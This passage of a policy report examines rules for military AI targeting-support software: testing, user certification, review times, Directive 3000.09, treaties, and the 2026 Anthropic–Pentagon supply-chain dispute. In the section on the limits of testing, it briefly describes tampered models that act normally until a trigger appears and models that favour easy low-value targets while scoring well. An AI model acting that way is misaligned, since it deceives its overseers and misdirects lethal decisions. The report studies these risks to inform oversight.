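A staff college could test this by randomly assigning officers to plan with or without the software for a year, then giving them all the same cases to decide without it. Graders could record whether each officer noticed the flats next door, asked how old the images were and considered waiting, without having to agree on which strikes were proportionate. If the officers who had used the software noticed less, that would be evidence of the loss Ringquist and Thompson fear.

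## Rules and working practices that limit operational use

Armed forces are already using decision-support systems without waiting for such experiments. For now, commanders depend on rules about where the software may run, how people must check it and which decisions a person must make. Each rule guards against a particular failure, and one does not make up for the lack of another. An army that tests its software thoroughly can still let officers approve targets without thinking, and an army that requires human approval may be using software that nobody has tested.

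### Use outside tested conditions

Software that did well in tests can fail when the terrain, the weather or the enemy changes. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a CSET brief that develops their earlier paper about Croesus and the oracles, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) give commanders detailed advice on this problem. Under their framework, a commander considers whether the system has a well-defined scope, whether its training data support its conclusions, and what the particular people and software involved can do together in that setting.

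The question about scope rules out general-purpose chatbots. In the earlier paper, Probasco and colleagues contrast a tool that works out which ground a sniper could see with a chatbot sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy", which identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, writes plans and sends commands to drones. An army can test the sniper tool on its single task but cannot test the chatbot on everything a user might ask, and the chatbot's friendly conversation encourages users to ask for more. Probasco and colleagues would still allow language models if each one were restricted to a defined set of tasks.

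The question about data affects how forecasts should be worded on screen. Probasco and colleagues prefer "in 90 per cent of cases where these indicators appeared, unrest followed" to "there is a 90 per cent chance of an uprising", because the longer version prompts the commander to ask how many cases there were. If unrest followed in nine of only ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent.

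CSET recommends five practices to accompany the framework, all concerning people rather than the technology. Commanders should authorise the software for a particular time, place and context, and withdraw permission when conditions change, much as they already tighten or relax rules of engagement. Operators should train on the system, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an exam before they qualify. Units should renew their certification regularly, sharing performance figures with data scientists. Each unit should have a Responsible AI Officer, similar to a weapons safety officer, who teaches the others and reports mishaps to a higher authority. Finally, units should record errors and harms. Probasco and colleagues would like armed forces to publish some of these records so that others can avoid the same mistakes.

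This advice is not binding until a commander or a ministry makes it an order. Probasco and colleagues have not tested it, but reason by analogy with the safety programmes that armed forces already run for weapons and workplaces. They call a training scheme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency an early leader in qualifying users, but give no results from it.

Regular certification could take little staff time. Suppose 80 per cent of a detector's flags were correct in tests, and an analyst now checks 50 flags a day by other means. At five minutes each, the checks take just over four hours a day. If the unit suspends the software whenever fewer than 35 of the 50 flags are correct, it will do so needlessly on about 3 per cent of days while the detector performs as it did in tests. If the enemy changes its camouflage and the share of correct flags falls to 60 per cent, the unit will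 have about a 90 per cent chance of catching the change on the first day.

Those "other means" are hard to find, because the analyst needs a reliable way to establish what each object was. In Somalia, the two sides often could not agree on who had died even after a strike. The unit also has a motive to count in the tool's favour, because it would lose something it relies on if the result were bad, and that is a reason to have outsiders do some of the counting.

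### Independent testing in the Pentagon

Congress created the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that the services and their contractors would not be the only judges of their own weapons. The office oversees tests under realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut in its staff, reportedly from 94 people to 46. He said a review had found redundant work, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

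The cut left the office with half as many people to notice a weak trial as use of Maven spreads. This does not prove that testing of Maven has got worse, because the services' own test agencies run most of the trials.

Section 1533 of the US defence act for 2026 provides for another body, a cross-functional team that will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite this provision and want the Pentagon to fund more testing before the framework is ready. Such a framework can be used to measure how good a model is, but not to decide who must choose the target.

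Testing also has limits. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular trigger appears in use. They also warn that a model might learn to favour low-value targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones. Such a model could score very well on accuracy while directing the staff's attention to the wrong targets. An earlier CSET summary, *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, recommends involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on. A general who knows the purpose of the attack may notice that the targets are real but unimportant.

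### Approval without judgement

Even a well-tested system makes mistakes, and an officer who approves everything it proposes will catch none of them. The ICRC calls this the "rubber stamp" trap.

There is little proof that training, the usual remedy, works, since the West Point study compared groups of people and did not train anyone. Oliverio reports that at the congressional hearing in September 2026, Chapa called for more AI education across the military and specialised training for people who work with targeting. The qualifying exams that CSET proposes could at least measure the problem. Examiners could hide wrong recommendations among right ones and see which officers catch them.

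Separate verification relies less on the individual officer's alertness. The ICRC recommends designing systems so that users can check an output against another source. The two sources have to be independent. At Minab, a second analyst using the same outdated intelligence would have repeated the mistake, but checking the school's website would have exposed it. The best evidence for this practice is still the civilian data from Berger and colleagues, in which a second person settled disagreements without seeing the AI's answer.

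A minimum review time is easy to order and enforce, since the software can keep the "accept" button inactive until the time has passed. The ICRC asks for enough time for deliberation but doesn't say how much. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a related experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to wait for the AI's advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to decide for themselves first. People in these three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice at once with an explanation. Participants also liked these designs least, so officers under pressure might look for ways round them. The main result combines the three designs, so it is weak evidence that waiting alone helps, and an officer made to wait may not use the time to deliberate.

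Recording a human judgement before showing the machine's has a clearer but mixed effect. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The practice therefore seems to reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

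Whether answering first is worthwhile depends on the system. The first officer in the invented case of the 2,000 vehicles ended with 1,643 correct judgements. If answering first cut her rates of switching to right and wrong advice by a third, to 40 and 20 per cent, wrong advice would mislead her 21 fewer times, but she would make 102 fewer corrections. Her total of correct judgements would fall to 1,562. An army that fears wrongful strikes much more than missed targets might still prefer her to answer first, provided most of the missed corrections involved real targets she had overlooked and not civilians she had marked as military.

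The practice also leaves a record of what the officer thought before the software influenced her. An army could use these records to work out how often the officer corrects the software and how often it corrects her, which almost no published military trial shows. This works only for questions a person can answer without the software. An officer could examine each of the 20 buildings proposed for a night's strikes and write down what she thinks it is, but she couldn't inspect 10,000 objects before looking at the detector's list.

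### What checking costs in time

All these measures give up some of the speed that armies buy the software for. In another invented example, a system recommends 300 targets, 30 of them wrong, and a cell of 20 people reviews them all. The shares of mistakes caught are assumed, and an army would have to measure them itself.

| Review of each target | Staff hours | Time for the cell | Mistakes caught | Mistakes left |
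|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-second look at the screen | 1.7 | 5 minutes | 3 | 27 |
| 5-minute review | 25 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 12 | 18 |
| 20-minute check against a separate source | 100 | 5 hours | 24 | 6 |

Replacing the quick look with the five-minute review prevents nine mistakes and takes about 2.6 more staff hours for each one prevented. Moving from the five-minute review to the separate source prevents 12 more, at just over six hours each. When the targets are buildings that will still be there tomorrow, avoiding 21 wrongful strikes is well worth five hours.

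Moving targets are different. Suppose that 10 of 100 vehicles are wrongly identified, and that a five-minute wait lets reviewers catch five of those mistakes but allows nine of the 90 real targets to escape. The wait is worthwhile if

5 × C > 9 × B

where C is again the cost of a mistaken strike and B the benefit of a successful one. A commander should therefore accept the delay if a mistaken strike is more than 1.8 times as bad as a successful one is good. B can be very large, for instance when the escaping vehicle carries a missile aimed at a city. Probasco and colleagues recall a rule that General Colin Powell made famous, by which a commander needs at least 40 per cent of the relevant information to decide but will often be too late after waiting for more than 70.

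It would make sense to vary the length of the required check with the time available, so that a building gets the full 20 minutes and a missile launcher gets two. This would prevent staff from using the urgency of a few targets to justify rushing the checks on all of them.

Checking also needs people. Probasco and colleagues warn that armies may respond to faster software by expecting commanders to "do more with less". If a cell of 20 replaced one of 2,000, it would need almost 17 hours to check 1,000 targets at 20 minutes each. The larger cell could have done this in ten minutes. An army that uses its whole efficiency gain to cut staff no longer has the people to make these checks.

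### Keeping legal decisions with people

Even thorough checking would not settle which decisions a person must make. The ICRC says humans must make the legal determinations, such as whether someone is a lawful target or whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. A commander may use a program's estimate of how many people a blast will kill, but the ICRC holds that no technical indicator can replace the commander's judgement. It advises particular caution with software that recommends actions or makes predictions. Users should be able to understand, challenge and disregard an output.

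The ICRC's views do not bind governments, but it presents them as consequences of law that already binds commanders. Under that law, the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions fall on the people who plan and carry out attacks. However, the ICRC does not define how much scrutiny is enough. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a target could claim to have made the determination himself, and a critic could not cite a minimum time in reply.

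Some military writers try to specify where in the command process people are needed. Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, an article for NATO's centre for command and control, describes missile defences that can fire by themselves once every subsystem shows green. He accepts the gain in speed but warns of circumstances that the designers did not foresee. He would scrutinise the ethics of decisions with lethal or strategic consequences more closely than those of other decisions. That is a reasonable way to allocate attention, but he offers little evidence about how well people perform at the points where he would put them.

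### Rules written for autonomous weapons

American forces have a binding rule on human judgement, but it covers weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A department summary adds that the weapons must have performed suitably under realistic conditions.

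The gap appears in the directive's definitions, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes. A semi-autonomous weapon, unlike an autonomous one, engages only the targets an operator has selected. If headquarters software finds a truck, labels it military, ranks it first and proposes a missile, and an officer clicks "accept" two seconds later, the missile is semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target. The directive governs the missile but not the software that did nearly all the selecting, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems".

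The boundary is partly arbitrary because it depends on where the software runs. The directive's full definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that find, cue and rank targets for their operators. The directive might therefore cover a target-ranking program in a missile launcher but not the same program on a headquarters computer.

Even for weapons, the central phrase, "appropriate levels", is vague. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the Pentagon kept the phrase when it revised the directive in 2023. The Arms Control Association objected that the new version again failed to clarify what it means. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens by quoting Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. That promise is also vague, because a single click would satisfy it.

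Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive to decision-support systems. The Pentagon would have to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. Lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare", as they already do with new weapons. They also propose that the Pentagon keep logs and the model's written reasoning for later audit. The logs matter more than the written reasoning, which may not be what produced the recommendation. The directive is a policy, so a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress.

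International efforts have a similar gap. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Endorsing states commit to having senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, testing systems for well-defined uses, training users to avoid automation bias, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments resemble CSET's advice. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it has no inspectors, so outsiders cannot tell whether a state has carried them out.

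The United Nations talks in Geneva could lead to a binding treaty, but they cover only lethal autonomous weapons. The states' draft text describes these as weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. Software that shows its choice to an officer for approval falls outside that description. The talks' mandate was to prepare elements of a possible instrument for a treaty review conference in November 2026, but they proceed by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that extends beyond weapons but is not binding.

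A treaty that covered decision support would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a program that recommends targets may look much like one that plans deliveries, and an army could change the program's settings after the inspectors left. Rules that require armies to keep records may be more practical than rules about software, since an investigator can check who reviewed a particular strike and for how long.

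### Limits set by suppliers

A company that sells software to an army can also set limits, either in the contract or by training the model to refuse certain requests. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over such limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

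Neither exclusion would have stopped Claude from ranking targets for an officer to approve, which is how Military Times described its role in Maven. The dispute was therefore much more about who may set limits than about whether AI should advise commanders.

After the talks failed, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he signed the formal determination on 3 March. The designation allows the Pentagon to keep a company's products out of its contractors' work as well as its own.

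The government argued mainly that neither the military nor its vendors could depend on a company that might withdraw its product at any time because of its "ideological" views, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. It cited an agency where Claude would not answer researchers' questions, and an operation under consideration that Anthropic had said its terms of use did not allow. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. The demand for all lawful uses also implies a claim about authority: Congress and the courts decide what armed forces may do, and elected leaders answer to voters for their orders, while a company answers mainly to its owners.

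Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for saying no. In its later request for a rehearing, it argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company, writing that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They also noted that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he issued the formal determination.

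The Pentagon had used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under one law was "unlawful retaliation", in the words of *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains, but it could not use wider powers to punish the company for its refusal and its public criticism.

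On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in this case covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority therefore did not require hostile intent, and held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malice.

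The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the ruling, noting that Anthropic had fixed the refusals the court cited and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed military version. It raises the question of whether a logistics firm that will not send staff into a war zone without protection is now a supply chain risk too.

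The government is right that a refusal in the middle of a battle could lead to deaths, whatever the supplier's motives. That is a reason to test the model on military tasks beforehand, fix the version in use and require notice before the supplier withdraws it. If these steps failed, the Pentagon could buy another model. None of this requires barring the company from other firms' defence work. Who should decide how the model is used is a harder question. A supplier may know better than its customer where a model becomes unreliable, which is a good reason for a limit on untested uses. It has no special knowledge of how much surveillance a democracy should permit, although it may still decline to take part.

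A supplier's limits are fragile protection for civilians because they bind only that supplier's customers, and an army can turn to a competitor with fewer conditions. The Pentagon also kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). No public evidence shows that either of Anthropic's exclusions changed a targeting decision.

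Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. The same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He said Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two exclusions at the centre of the court cases. While the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can continue to order contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department.
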